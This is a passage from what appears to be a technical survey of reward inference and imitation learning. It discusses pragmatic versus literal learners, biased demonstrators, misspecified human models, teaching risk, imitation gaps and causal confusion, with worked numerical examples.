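The ranking holds in both columns, but the better choice of robot differs between them. On the grass, a designer loses 0.06 by wrongly choosing the literal robot and 0.08 by wrongly choosing the pragmatic one, so the pragmatic robot is better only if more than 60% of people are teaching. With the blocks, those losses are 0.25 and 0.125, so the pragmatic robot is better if more than a third of people are teaching.

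The theorem guarantees that the literal learner has the better worst case, since it never does worse than U(H₀, R₀). This is a reason to choose the literal learner if the designer mainly fears a bad outcome. To get the best average result, the designer needs to know how many people teach and how much a pragmatic learner would gain from them, which can't be determined from the ranking.

### The two learners with real people

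Milli and Dragan tested both learners on the demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment. Each learner had to pick the most likely of the eight reward functions and was scored on how often it was right. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse when people were just doing the task than the literal learner did when people were teaching.

The pragmatic learner did slightly worse than the literal one when people were trying to teach, even though it should have had the advantage there. When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic learner did better, as expected. The real teachers must therefore have differed from the model in ways that hurt the pragmatic learner more than the literal one.

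Some people in the teaching group may not have been teaching. Milli and Dragan checked whether the teaching model or the doing model fitted each person better. The teaching model fitted 70.0% of the people who were supposed to teach better, and the doing model fitted 89.7% of those who were just doing the task better. In simulations where only 70% of the teachers taught, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

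People could also switch between teaching and doing from one step to the next. Milli and Dragan fitted a mixed model in which each action comes from the teaching model with some probability and otherwise from the doing model. A probability of one half fitted the group best, and the mixture described people far better than either pure model. Even a mixture with 1% of one model and 99% of the other was a large improvement, presumably because each pure model gives almost no probability to some things people do. When all the simulated teachers used the same half-and-half mixture, the pragmatic learner was still right 97% of the time. When each simulated teacher used the mixture that best fitted one real person, the learner's accuracy fell to 90%.

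These differences between people explain only part of the result. At 90%, the pragmatic learner would still have beaten the literal one, so the real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways. Milli and Dragan take this as the main reason to prefer a literal learner, because a designer can allow for people who don't teach but not for deviations that nobody has thought of.

They also gave the pragmatic learner the mixed model, which does not assume that everyone teaches all the time. This did not improve its accuracy with the real teachers, even though the mixed model predicted their behaviour much better.

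### Predicting behaviour and inferring rewards

It seems odd that a more accurate model of people would not help a learner to understand them. Milli and Dragan prove that it can even make the learner worse, using an abstract example with nine observations. It is easier to follow with tea. Suppose the robot has watched nine walks and can check afterwards which owner took each one:

| Owner | Crossed the rug | Went through the hall | Took the detour |
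|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Careful | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Its indifferent owner crosses the rug with probability ⅔ and uses the hall with probability ⅓, while its careful owner uses the hall with probability ⅓ and takes the detour with probability ⅔. Model B is the same for the indifferent owner but reverses the careful owner's probabilities, giving ⅔ for the hall and ⅓ for the detour.

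Each model's score as a *predictor* is the product of the probabilities it gives to the nine walks. Model A scores (⅔)⁶(⅓)³ and model B scores (⅔)⁴(⅓)⁵, so model A's score is four times model B's.

To score them at *inference*, suppose the robot starts at 50% for each owner and has to work out who took each walk. Crossing the rug and taking the detour each identify the owner with certainty under both models, so only the three walks through the hall matter. Model A considers both owners equally likely to use the hall, so it gives the correct owner a probability of ½ each time, for a total of (½)³ = 0.125. Model B gives the careful owner ⅔ and the indifferent owner ⅓. Two of the three walks were by the careful owner, so its total is (⅔)² × ⅓ = 0.148. The worse predictor is better at inference. (The paper misprints the exponent in this last product as 3, which would reverse the comparison.)

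The example depends on the robot's starting probabilities. The careful owner took six of the nine walks, but the robot began with a 50% probability for that owner. If it had begun at ⅔, model A would have scored 0.148 and model B only 0.128. Model B did better in the example because its mistake about the hall happened to offset the mistake in the starting probabilities.

The coloured-tile experiment did not have that problem, because each participant demonstrated all eight reward functions once and the learner considered them equally likely at the start. But prediction and inference can also come apart for another reason. By Bayes' rule,

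P(behaviour | reward) × P(reward) = P(reward | behaviour) × P(behaviour)

A model can therefore improve its predictions by getting P(behaviour) right, which means capturing what people commonly do whatever the reward is. Suppose many people loop around on the grid under every reward function. A model that includes this habit will predict their routes better, but the habit is no evidence of which tiles are safe. If the same change makes the model slightly worse at distinguishing the rewards, the learner will infer the reward less accurately even though its predictions have improved. Milli and Dragan suggest fitting models directly for inference, but they point out that this is harder to compute because each probability then depends on every candidate reward.

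### How strong is the case for a literal learner?

Milli and Dragan conclude from their data that the robot should be literal whether or not the person is teaching. This goes further than their theorem, and the evidence for it is weak because the literal learner's advantage was not statistically significant when people were trying to teach. The data suggest that the pragmatic learner did not produce the gain its designers would have hoped for, but they don't establish that it was worse.

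The significant comparison doesn't show which learner to choose either, because it changes both the person and the learner. Teachers were easier to learn from, both for the standard IRL algorithm and for the human observers. A literal learner with teachers could therefore do better than a pragmatic learner with everyone else, even if the two learners were equally good. To choose between them, a designer needs to test both learners with the same people.

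These results all come from about 30 teachers on one small grid. If the 70.0% means that 21 of 30 people fitted the teaching model better, the calculated 95% interval for the true share is about 52% to 83%. In the grass example, the pragmatic robot needs at least 60%, so this range is too wide to show which robot would be better.

The pragmatic learner may also have had a poor model of teaching. Milli and Dragan took its settings from Ho and colleagues (2018), who had chosen them to make simulated routes look roughly like human ones, and other settings might have worked better for inference. The score counted only whether the learner identified exactly the right reward function, so a mistake about a tile it would never need to cross counted as much as one that would lose it points. The teachers also believed they were teaching another person, and might have taught a robot differently.

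A pragmatic learner also makes more work for the person. Somebody who is just doing the task needs to know what she wants and how to get it. To teach well, she also has to know which rewards the learner is considering, what it believes so far and how each of her actions will change those beliefs. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that planning, reasoning about another mind and combining the two are all demanding to compute. Their theory describes the problem a teacher has to solve, and they don't claim to know how people solve it. Milli and Dragan consider it unrealistic to expect a person to find the most informative demonstration, so their simulated teacher is only more likely to choose informative ones. Without special advice, most of Cakmak and Lopes's participants did not choose an optimal set of demonstrations.

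A person who doesn't bother to teach a literal robot loses only the benefit of teaching. But she can mislead a pragmatic robot by acting normally. For example, if she walks on the pavement although grass is allowed, the robot may infer that it should avoid grass. To prevent this, she would have to remember that the robot always interprets her actions as messages.

A learner could instead try to infer whether the demonstrator is teaching. *Communication in Action* includes a simulated observer that starts out unsure about this and infers it along with the reward. Given the human demonstrations, the observer assigned a higher probability of teaching to the people who were teaching, both on the coloured tiles and with the jumpers (p < 0.001 for both). It also learned more from them. So behaviour contains some information about whether a person is teaching, but the result is an average over many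 demonstrations, and a robot would have to judge each person individually. Milli and Dragan's attempt to use a mixed model suggests that this information may not be enough to improve the robot's inferences.

Milli and Dragan propose keeping the learner simple and helping people to teach it. People can predict a simple robot more easily, so they can better choose a demonstration that it will interpret correctly. The coloured-tile experiment gives this idea some support. Its participants had practised the learner's side of the task before they taught, and a standard algorithm with no model of teaching learned more from them.

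## What happens when the expert makes mistakes the learner does not expect?

A learner that models the expert as noisily rational expects mistakes, but only random ones. If the tea robot's owner stumbles onto the rug on one walk in ten, the other nine still show that she avoids it. But if she makes the same mistake every time, the learner will conclude that she wants to do it.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows which mistakes a learner can tolerate. Suppose the learner assumes a noisily rational expert, sees unlimited behaviour, and then plans in the same environment. It is guaranteed to find the right policy if the expert picks the best action more often than any other in every situation, regardless of how she spreads her remaining choices. If her most frequent choice is sometimes wrong, the learner loses this guarantee. The paper also proves that a learner that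 assumes a perfect expert is not robust to any deviation from that assumption.

### Giving in to temptation

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person whose most frequent choice may well be the wrong one. Alice sets out for a vegetarian café, but her route passes a donut shop and she goes in. Their model of her uses hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward d steps away by 1 + kd. Suppose that k is 1, a step is a minute, and Alice values the café at 19 and donuts at 10. One donut shop is near her starting point and another is on the way to the café:

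| Where Alice is | Nearest donuts | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 minutes away: 10/5 = 2.00 | 7 minutes away: 19/8 = 2.38 |
| Just before the second donut shop | 1 minute away: 10/2 = 5.00 | 3 minutes away: 19/4 = 4.75 |

Alice is *naive*, meaning she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth has the same preferences but is *sophisticated*. She knows that she would give in, so she takes an eight-minute route that avoids the second shop. The café is then worth 19/9 = 2.11 to her, still more than the nearer donuts.

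Suppose a literal learner expects people to end up at their preferred place on 90% of trips, and initially considers donuts and the café equally likely to be Alice's favourite. If it sees her eat donuts twice and reach the café once, it will put the odds that she prefers donuts at 9 to 1. After eight trips to the donut shop and two to the café, its odds will be about 530,000 to 1, so more data makes it surer of the wrong answer. If it then fetches her lunch, it will bring donuts, and she will lose 9 each time.

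The learner that Evans and colleagues built infers preferences, beliefs, noise and the type of planner together. From three trips, two for donuts and one to the café by the longer route, it inferred a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for donuts and had to treat the long route as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% (±7 points) chose the café, so they were about evenly split and did not simply count the visits.

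People's explanations also depended on what else they knew. In another experiment, 120 people who had already seen trips to the café rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's walk, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. Another 71 people, who saw one walk with no background and wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. For example, Alice might not have known that the nearer shop was open, or might have liked the second shop's donuts better.

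### One behaviour, many planners

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never determine which explanation of it is right. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's foresight, biases and blunders, and her behaviour is the policy p(R).

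The next premise is that many pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. In fact, every reward function fits if it comes with a suitable planner, such as one that outputs her actual policy whatever the reward is. Alice's walk has at least these explanations:

| Planner | Reward | Why she went into the donut shop |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic discounter | Café 19, donuts 10 | She meant to reach the café and gave in |
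| Ignores the reward | 0 for everything | She would have done so whatever she wanted |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | It was exactly what she wanted |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | It was the worst thing she could do |
| Hyperbolic discounter with the aim reversed | Café −19, donuts −10 | She was heading for the place she hates most and settled for one she hates less |

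Watching the expert in more environments can reduce the ambiguity that even perfect demonstrations leave, but it can't distinguish between the pairs in the table, because they all predict the same behaviour from Alice in every situation. The potential loss is also large. Whatever the robot does, some reward function that fits her behaviour gives it at least half the greatest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

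Scientists usually prefer the simplest of the theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to compute Alice's policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the three middle rows of the table need only a description of the policy and a few extra lines of code, so they are close to the minimum complexity. The program for the pair in the last row needs two more minus signs than the program for the pair in the first.

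The final premise is that a sensible account of a person is much longer than the shortest possible one, because it has to specify every bias in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and their answers vary with culture and even with the order of the questions. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this premise as a conjecture, since defining "sensible" precisely would nearly solve the problem.

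The reversed reward is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If the sensible account were the simplest of all, the reversed version would still be almost as simple. Even a small difference in length can matter, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability for every extra bit, so ten extra bits reduce it about a thousandfold. But which of the two accounts is shorter depends on the programming language, and the preferences we infer should not depend on whether that language has a built-in command for finding a maximum or a minimum.

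### Assumptions, other evidence and data

People often agree when they judge each other's preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they did not learn from observation alone. These assumptions can be modest. If the learner assumes that people are usually good at getting what they want, it can reject planners that ignore or reverse the reward. But it can't reject the idea that Alice wanted to do exactly what she did, since that would make her perfectly rational. To exclude this possibility, the learner must also restrict the reward, for example by giving each restaurant a fixed value.

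Evidence about how somebody thinks could also help identify their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a full house who calls her opponent's bet. She will win unless he has four tens. She may call because she wants his money and trusts the odds, or because she wants to flatter him by losing and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites. An observer who could see whether she was calculating from the cards or from his manner could tell which reward she had. But the observer would need to know what each process in her head represents, which is itself a hard problem.

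Programming a learner to assume a particular bias is risky because the expert may have a different one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the time. A learner that assumed hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

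Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They trained a neural network to turn a map and a reward into the demonstrator's policy. The learner then searched for the reward that would make the network produce newly observed behaviour. They assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. Because this would not rule out the reversed reward, they added one of two further assumptions. In one method, they gave the learner the demonstrator's reward for 7,000 of its 8,000 examples. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adapted it to the demonstrator.

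They tested both methods on simulated demonstrators in 14-by-14 grids. Six demonstrators had no noise: an optimal one, a naive and a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a short-sighted one, and two that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were noisy versions of these. The scores show how much of the maximum reward the learner earned by planning with its inferred reward, averaged over each group of six (arithmetic):

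| Learner's model of the demonstrator | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that imitates an optimal planner | 87% | 47% |
| Network that imitates a noisily rational planner | 75% | 85% |
| Network trained on tasks with known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts out optimal and adapts | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planner for an optimal demonstrator | 96% | 48% |

Without noise, learning the demonstrator's bias worked no better than assuming the demonstrator was optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that as long as the demonstrator eventually reaches the best square, a learner that assumes optimality can find that square and stay there. Learning the bias helped most with noisy hyperbolic discounters. For them, the method with known rewards scored almost 99%, compared with about 76% for the noisily rational network.

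Shah and colleagues conclude that replacing an exact planner with an approximate network reduces performance more than learning the demonstrator's bias improves it. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1% and the network with known rewards scored 86.9%. The conclusion holds only for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner did far worse with noisy demonstrators because it had no model of noise.

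One version learned the planner and the reward together without starting from an optimal planner. When the walls moved, it predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions more accurately than any other method, at 72.4%, but acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Together, the planner and reward it learned fitted the behaviour, but the reward was useless as an account of what the demonstrator wanted, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

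The method with known rewards is harder to use with people, because researchers must first find out what they want. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) uses simulated demonstrators for this reason. If researchers infer people's rewards using a wrong theory of bias, they will test the learner against wrong answers. They can avoid this by paying people for points in a game, but people may show different biases there than in everyday life.

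### How much does a wrong model cost?

No model of people will be perfect, and even a small error in the model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves this for tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing a steering angle. For any model and any set of demonstrations, the paper constructs a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data. Making a few exact angles much more likely hardly changes the overall distribution, but the learner sees only those angles.

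Real people are unlikely to have quirks that match the data so neatly. Hong and colleagues therefore also prove a more hopeful result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how badly the model predicts the person's actions in the situations she reaches. The number c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never lead her to prefer vanilla. If the condition holds, halving the divergence halves the greatest possible average error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the condition doesn't hold.

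The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For a person who discounts the future more steeply than the learner assumes, Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most

2 × number of actions × largest reward × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where γ₁ and γ₂ are the assumed and true discount factors. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and factors of 0.9 and 0.8, this comes to 40. A learner that assumed she chose completely at random would have a divergence of at most 1.4 (arithmetic). The true divergence may be far below 40, but the formula can't show that.

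The experiments are more reassuring. In three small grids, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated how often their moves would go astray. Small differences between the learner's model and these people's behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward, and the errors grew less than in proportion to the differences. The researchers then recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways, so a learner that modelled them as competent would infer the wrong location for the pad. As the researchers mixed more of the players' real behaviour into the learner's model, its estimate improved steadily.

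This test was easier than real modelling would be. The unknown reward was a single number, the position of the pad, and every change to the model moved it directly towards the right answer. A designer who corrects one bias but leaves three others in place cannot be sure that the correction will bring the model closer to the right answer.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues, concluding that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. They object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, leave it unclear how often log-concavity holds, and measure error as the plain distance between rewards, which can mislead. For example, rewards of 0.01 and 0 for two options are very close to rewards of 0 and 0.01, but they lead to opposite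 choices. Doubling a large reward moves it a long way without changing which choices are best. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance that is zero only when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

This can happen when the learner's discount factor is wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that none of the standard models then guarantees that the learner will infer a reward with the correct best policy. For example, a learner that assumes a factor of 0.9 can't rule out the potentials from the hall and dining room example, which favour the hall by 0.1 if the true factor is 0.89. It also can't rule out potentials a hundred times larger, which work out to favour the hall by 10.

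The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate consider what could go wrong for any reward the learner might infer, while Hong and colleagues report the failures they observed in a few tasks where the reward had only one unknown number. A designer who can restrict the reward that tightly has more reason for optimism.

### When a known bias reveals more

A biased demonstrator can even be easier to learn from than a perfect one, provided that the learner models the bias correctly. Suppose the learner knows that donuts are worth 10 to Alice. If she were a perfect planner who didn't mind the walk, she would go to the café whenever it was worth more than 10, so her choice would reveal nothing else about its value. Because she is tempted, she reveals more. She set out for the café, so its value V satisfies V/8 > 10/5, or V > 16. She then gave in, so V/4 < 10/2, or V < 20. The conclusion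 depends on the k that the learner assumes:

| Assumed k | Inferred value of the café |
|---|---|
| 0 (no bias) | at most 10 |
| 0.5 | 15 to 16.7 |
| 1 (correct) | 16 to 20 |
| 2 | 16.7 to 23.3 |

Chan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with many kinds of bias. They measured how much a demonstrator reveals about her reward using the *mutual information* between her reward and her policy, which is high when people with different rewards behave differently. They also proved that there are tasks of any size in which perfect behaviour reveals nothing about the reward and some irrational behaviour reveals it exactly.

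In their driving task, the driver has to merge into traffic and has one of four possible rewards. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars under all four rewards. A driver who plans only three or five steps ahead also merges, unless speed matters a lot to her. Then she overtakes by going off the road.

| Steps the driver plans ahead | Information gained | Similarity of inferred and true reward | Share of the best return |
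|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.696 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.562 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 0.004 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Identifying one of four equally likely rewards takes ln 4, or 1.386 nats, of information. The most short-sighted driver provides half of that, and the most far-sighted provides almost none. The difference in return is much smaller because a learner can drive fairly well without knowing exactly what the driver wants.

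Chan and colleagues also tested small random environments with 64 possible rewards. Every kind of bias except the one that distorts gains and losses had at least one setting that taught the learner more than perfect behaviour did (p < 0.001). But this result compares each bias at its best setting, and many other settings made inference worse. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) reports that when a person has to choose between two options without knowing all the facts, greater uncertainty also makes it easier to infer how she weighs one kind of mistake against another, even if her decisions are not optimal.

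All this depends on the learner having roughly the right model of the expert. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated biased people as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. It often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, as with Alice when k is 0.5 or 2. A learner that confused two forms of short-sightedness also did better than one that assumed only noise.

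Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act irrationally, for instance short-sightedly, when they demonstrate a task. This would be a kind of instructive demonstration, but it could be dangerous outside a simulator, where a driver who followed the advice might drive off the road.

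## What happens when the expert and the learner see, know or can do different things?

An expert with no biases can still teach the wrong lesson if the learner sees, knows or can do different things than she can. Suppose the tea robot has no sensor for rugs. It can tell that its owner's detour takes six steps, but not that the detour avoids the rug. If it tries to match the counts it can see, any six-step route will do, including one that crosses three squares of rug. For a careful owner, that route has a reward of −9, compared with −6 for her own.

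### Features the learner is missing

Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, measure how much a learner in this position can lose. They describe its view by a matrix A, so that it sees Aφ(s) where the expert sees φ(s). The matrix may drop some features or blend several into one. A difference v between the feature counts of two policies is invisible to the learner if Av = 0. The *teaching risk* is

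ρ = the largest value of w\*·v, over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

where w\* is the list of true weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. It is the most reward that can hang on an invisible difference of size 1. A risk of 0 means that the learner sees everything that matters, and a risk of 1 means that it sees nothing that matters. If the learner simply lacks some features, the risk is the square root of the sum of their squared weights. The careful owner's weights of −1 and −1 become −0.71 and −0.71 after scaling, so without a rug sensor the risk is 0.71.

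Haug and colleagues prove that if the learner nearly matches the demonstrated feature counts, as far as it can see them, then

loss < ε/σ(A) + ρ × D

ε limits the mismatch that the learner can see, and σ(A) corrects for how much the learner's view shrinks visible differences. D is the largest distance between the feature counts of any two policies. The tea robot matches the six steps exactly, so the first term is zero. The distance between the two actual routes, 3, can replace D. The loss is then at most 0.71 × 3 ≈ 2.12, or 3 in the original units, which equals the owner's actual loss.

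Under a technical assumption, they also prove that whenever the risk is above zero, the expert's best policy is not optimal under any reward the learner can express. In the tea robot example, the owner should have taken four steps if steps are bad, and should never have sat down if steps are good, so a noisily rational model would have to treat her detour as a mistake.

In one of their examples, a demonstration that earns less reward is safer for the learner to imitate. A corridor has five cells with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner can only tell whether it is in the middle one. The expert walks to the right-hand end and steps back and forth between the last two cells, averaging 0.75 per step. A learner that matches what it sees could do the same at the left-hand end and average −0.75. If the expert instead steps back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its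 right, she averages only 0.25, but the learner can do no worse than −0.25. The second demonstration limits the learner's possible loss, but it still doesn't teach the learner which side is better. A learner that picks a side at random averages zero after either demonstration.

As a remedy, Haug and colleagues propose teaching the learner features before demonstrating. In each round, the teacher picks from a fixed list the feature that lowers the risk most, teaches it, and then gives a demonstration. For a robot, a new feature could be an extra sensor, and for a person it could be a hint about what to watch. In the corridor, the risk falls from 1 to 0.77 once the learner can recognise the right-hand end, and to 0.45 once it can recognise both ends (arithmetic).

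In simulated grids with 100 features, this method did much better than teaching random features, and almost as well as a far slower method that simulated the learner's training with every candidate feature. Learners often performed well even when the risk was high, especially if distant rewards counted nearly as much as immediate ones, so the bound poorly predicts the typical loss. The teacher also has to know the true weights and what the learner can see. A person who doesn't know which sensors her robot has can't use the method directly, though she can still ask whether the robot can detect what she cares about.

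### An expert who knows more than the learner

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a room with four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a code, which the learner could find only by trial and error. The other three need no code. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2, and their positions change every time. The expert knows which door gives 2 and always opens it.

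A learner without the expert's knowledge sees the expert open each of the three doors equally often, so it learns to pick one at random. Its average reward is (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. It would have done better with the first door, but the expert never showed it how to enter the code.

Weihs and colleagues call the difference between the two policies the *imitation gap*. They prove that the best possible imitator averages the expert's policy over all the states that look the same to the learner. More demonstrations only make the learner's estimate of this average more precise, and the average can be a bad policy even if every action the expert took was right. In another of their examples, the goal is at one end of a corridor. Suppose each end is 10 squares away and the learner can see only the next square. The expert can see the goal and needs 10 steps. A sensible learner would pick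 a side, walk until it could see the end, and turn back if the goal wasn't there, which takes 19 steps on average. The imitator moves left or right at random until it sees an end, and needs 91 steps on average (both averages were calculated for this example).

Inferring a reward doesn't automatically solve this. If the learner assumes the expert knew no more than it does, it will conclude that all three free doors are better than the one with the code. If it correctly models her knowledge, it can infer that she values the prize more than the first door. But it still can't tell how bad the wrong doors are, because she never risked opening one.

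Roboticists create this gap deliberately. They train a *privileged teacher*, a program that can use exact positions or a full map in simulation, then train a student to imitate it from cameras and other onboard sensors. *TAME-Nav* (2026) says the approach is widespread in legged robots and warns that a teacher becomes hard to imitate if it relies too much on information the student lacks. *Hindsight Self-Distillation* (2026) derives the same averaging result for a student whose teacher can see the future, and *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) finds a similar mismatch when a language-model teacher has seen the solution.

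One remedy is to give the student a memory. *Prompt-responsive Object Retrieval with Memory-augmented Student-Teacher Learning* (2025) describes students that work out hidden properties of their environment from their recent observations. Memory only helps if those observations contain the missing information, and they don't if someone has just reshuffled the doors.

Weihs and colleagues propose ADVISOR, which trains an auxiliary learner only to imitate the expert. The main learner also imitates where the auxiliary learner can confidently reproduce the expert's action, and elsewhere uses trial and error to increase its reward. They report that ADVISOR outperformed both pure imitation and pure reinforcement learning on a set of thirteen tasks. But ADVISOR needs a reward signal, and people often teach by demonstration because they can't write one down.

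Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, change the teacher instead. In one of their tasks, the teacher sees every neighbouring cell and never has to turn, while the student sees only the three cells in front of it and has to look around. A student can match its teacher exactly if the teacher's actions depend only on what the student can also see. RAIL therefore trains an encoder to turn the two views of the same moment into nearly the same code, and the teacher acts on this code alone. The encoder is not trained on the reward, because the code would then come to include information that helps the teacher but that the student can't see. In simulations, RAIL reduced the imitation gap and outperformed strong alternatives without further training of the student. It too needs a known reward to train the teacher.

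A simpler idea, and the most promising one for human demonstrators, is to hide some of the task information from the expert so that she has to explore. She performs each task less efficiently, but the learner can do what she demonstrates. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in video games and in a real task where a robot inserts pegs into holes. Learners that copied blindfolded experts did better on new tasks than learners that copied fully informed ones. According to the paper's analysis, the error on new tasks scales with √(I/m), where I is the amount of task information the expert has and m is the number of tasks she demonstrates. An expert with a quarter of the information would need to demonstrate only a quarter as many tasks for the same error.

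### Copying the wrong cue

A learner can also fail because it sees too much. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car that learns to brake from video of a human driver. Without the dashboard in view, the car would have to learn to brake for pedestrians. But if the video includes the dashboard, it shows a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, so the car learns to brake when the light is on. When the car drives itself, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for pedestrians.

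*Causal confusion* occurs when the learner mistakes something that merely accompanies the expert's action for its cause. Tests on held-out demonstrations don't reveal the mistake, because the accompanying feature is just as predictive there. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in a realistic driving game. Adding the car's recent path to the learner's input improved its predictions of the expert, but the car then averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4 and needed 2.9 interventions instead of 1.3. The collision counts varied a lot, so they are weak evidence on their own, but two earlier driving studies had also found that history made imitation worse. A driver's last action usually predicts the next one, so a learner with access to history can predict the demonstrations well by repeating the previous action.

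To find the true causes, de Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. They then test the subsets, either by asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets disagree or by letting the network act and recording its total reward. On two control tasks, letting the network act recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts. DAgger is a standard algorithm that lets the learner act and asks the expert what she would do in the situations it reaches. It needed hundreds of answers to do as well as their expert-based method on one task and tens of thousands on the other. But asking the expert didn't work for the Atari games they tried, and in all these tests the researchers had added the misleading cue themselves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets the habit of repeating the last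 action and needs only recorded demonstrations.

Learned rewards can have the same fault. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which learners inferred the wrong reward even from large numbers of human preferences. Demonstrations designed to teach made learning more efficient but did not prevent this error.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

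An agent that learns to predict an expert can draw false conclusions from its own actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. An expert who knows which arm is best pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

Suppose an agent has learned these probabilities but doesn't know which arm is best on this machine. It imitates the expert by sampling an action from its predictions, and happens to pull arm 3, which pays nothing. When the *expert* pulls arm 3, this is good evidence that arm 3 is best. The agent's own pull was a guess and is no evidence at all. If the agent doesn't make this distinction, its beliefs go wrong (arithmetic):

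| Probability that arm 3 is best | Own pull treated as the expert's | Own pull treated as a guess |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% |
| After pulling arm 3 | 60% | 20% |
| After arm 3 pays nothing | 33% | 8% |

After the failure, the confused agent gives arm 3 a higher probability of being best than it did at the start. The agent treats its own pulls as evidence, so each pull multiplies the odds by 6 (0.6/0.1). Each failure only divides them by 3 (0.75/0.25), so every failed pull doubles the odds. After three failures in a row, the agent is 67% sure that arm 3 is best, when the correct figure is just under 1%. Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of such an agent, and in two of them it settled on a wrong arm. In three runs where the agent did not treat its own pulls as evidence, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end.

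The correct update keeps the evidence from the outcome and drops the evidence from the choice:

P(best arm | own pull, outcome) ∝ P(best arm) × P(outcome | best arm, pull)

To train an agent to do this, Ortega and colleagues let it act and then have an expert who knows the task say what she would have done at that point. The agent learns from her answer but continues from its own action. DAgger collects the same kind of answers to help the agent deal with unfamiliar situations, which a good enough model might handle without help. In Ortega and colleagues' setting, the agent needs the answers no matter how good its model is or how much data it has.

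Recorded demonstrations are generally not enough to teach an agent that doesn't know what the expert knows about the task. If the agent acts differently from the expert, the recording can't show what would have happened next, and another recording that starts with the agent's action may come from a different task. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues called learning from recordings alone an open problem. The resulting error is small if the agent's observations soon reveal which task it faces.

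### Options the demonstrator did not have

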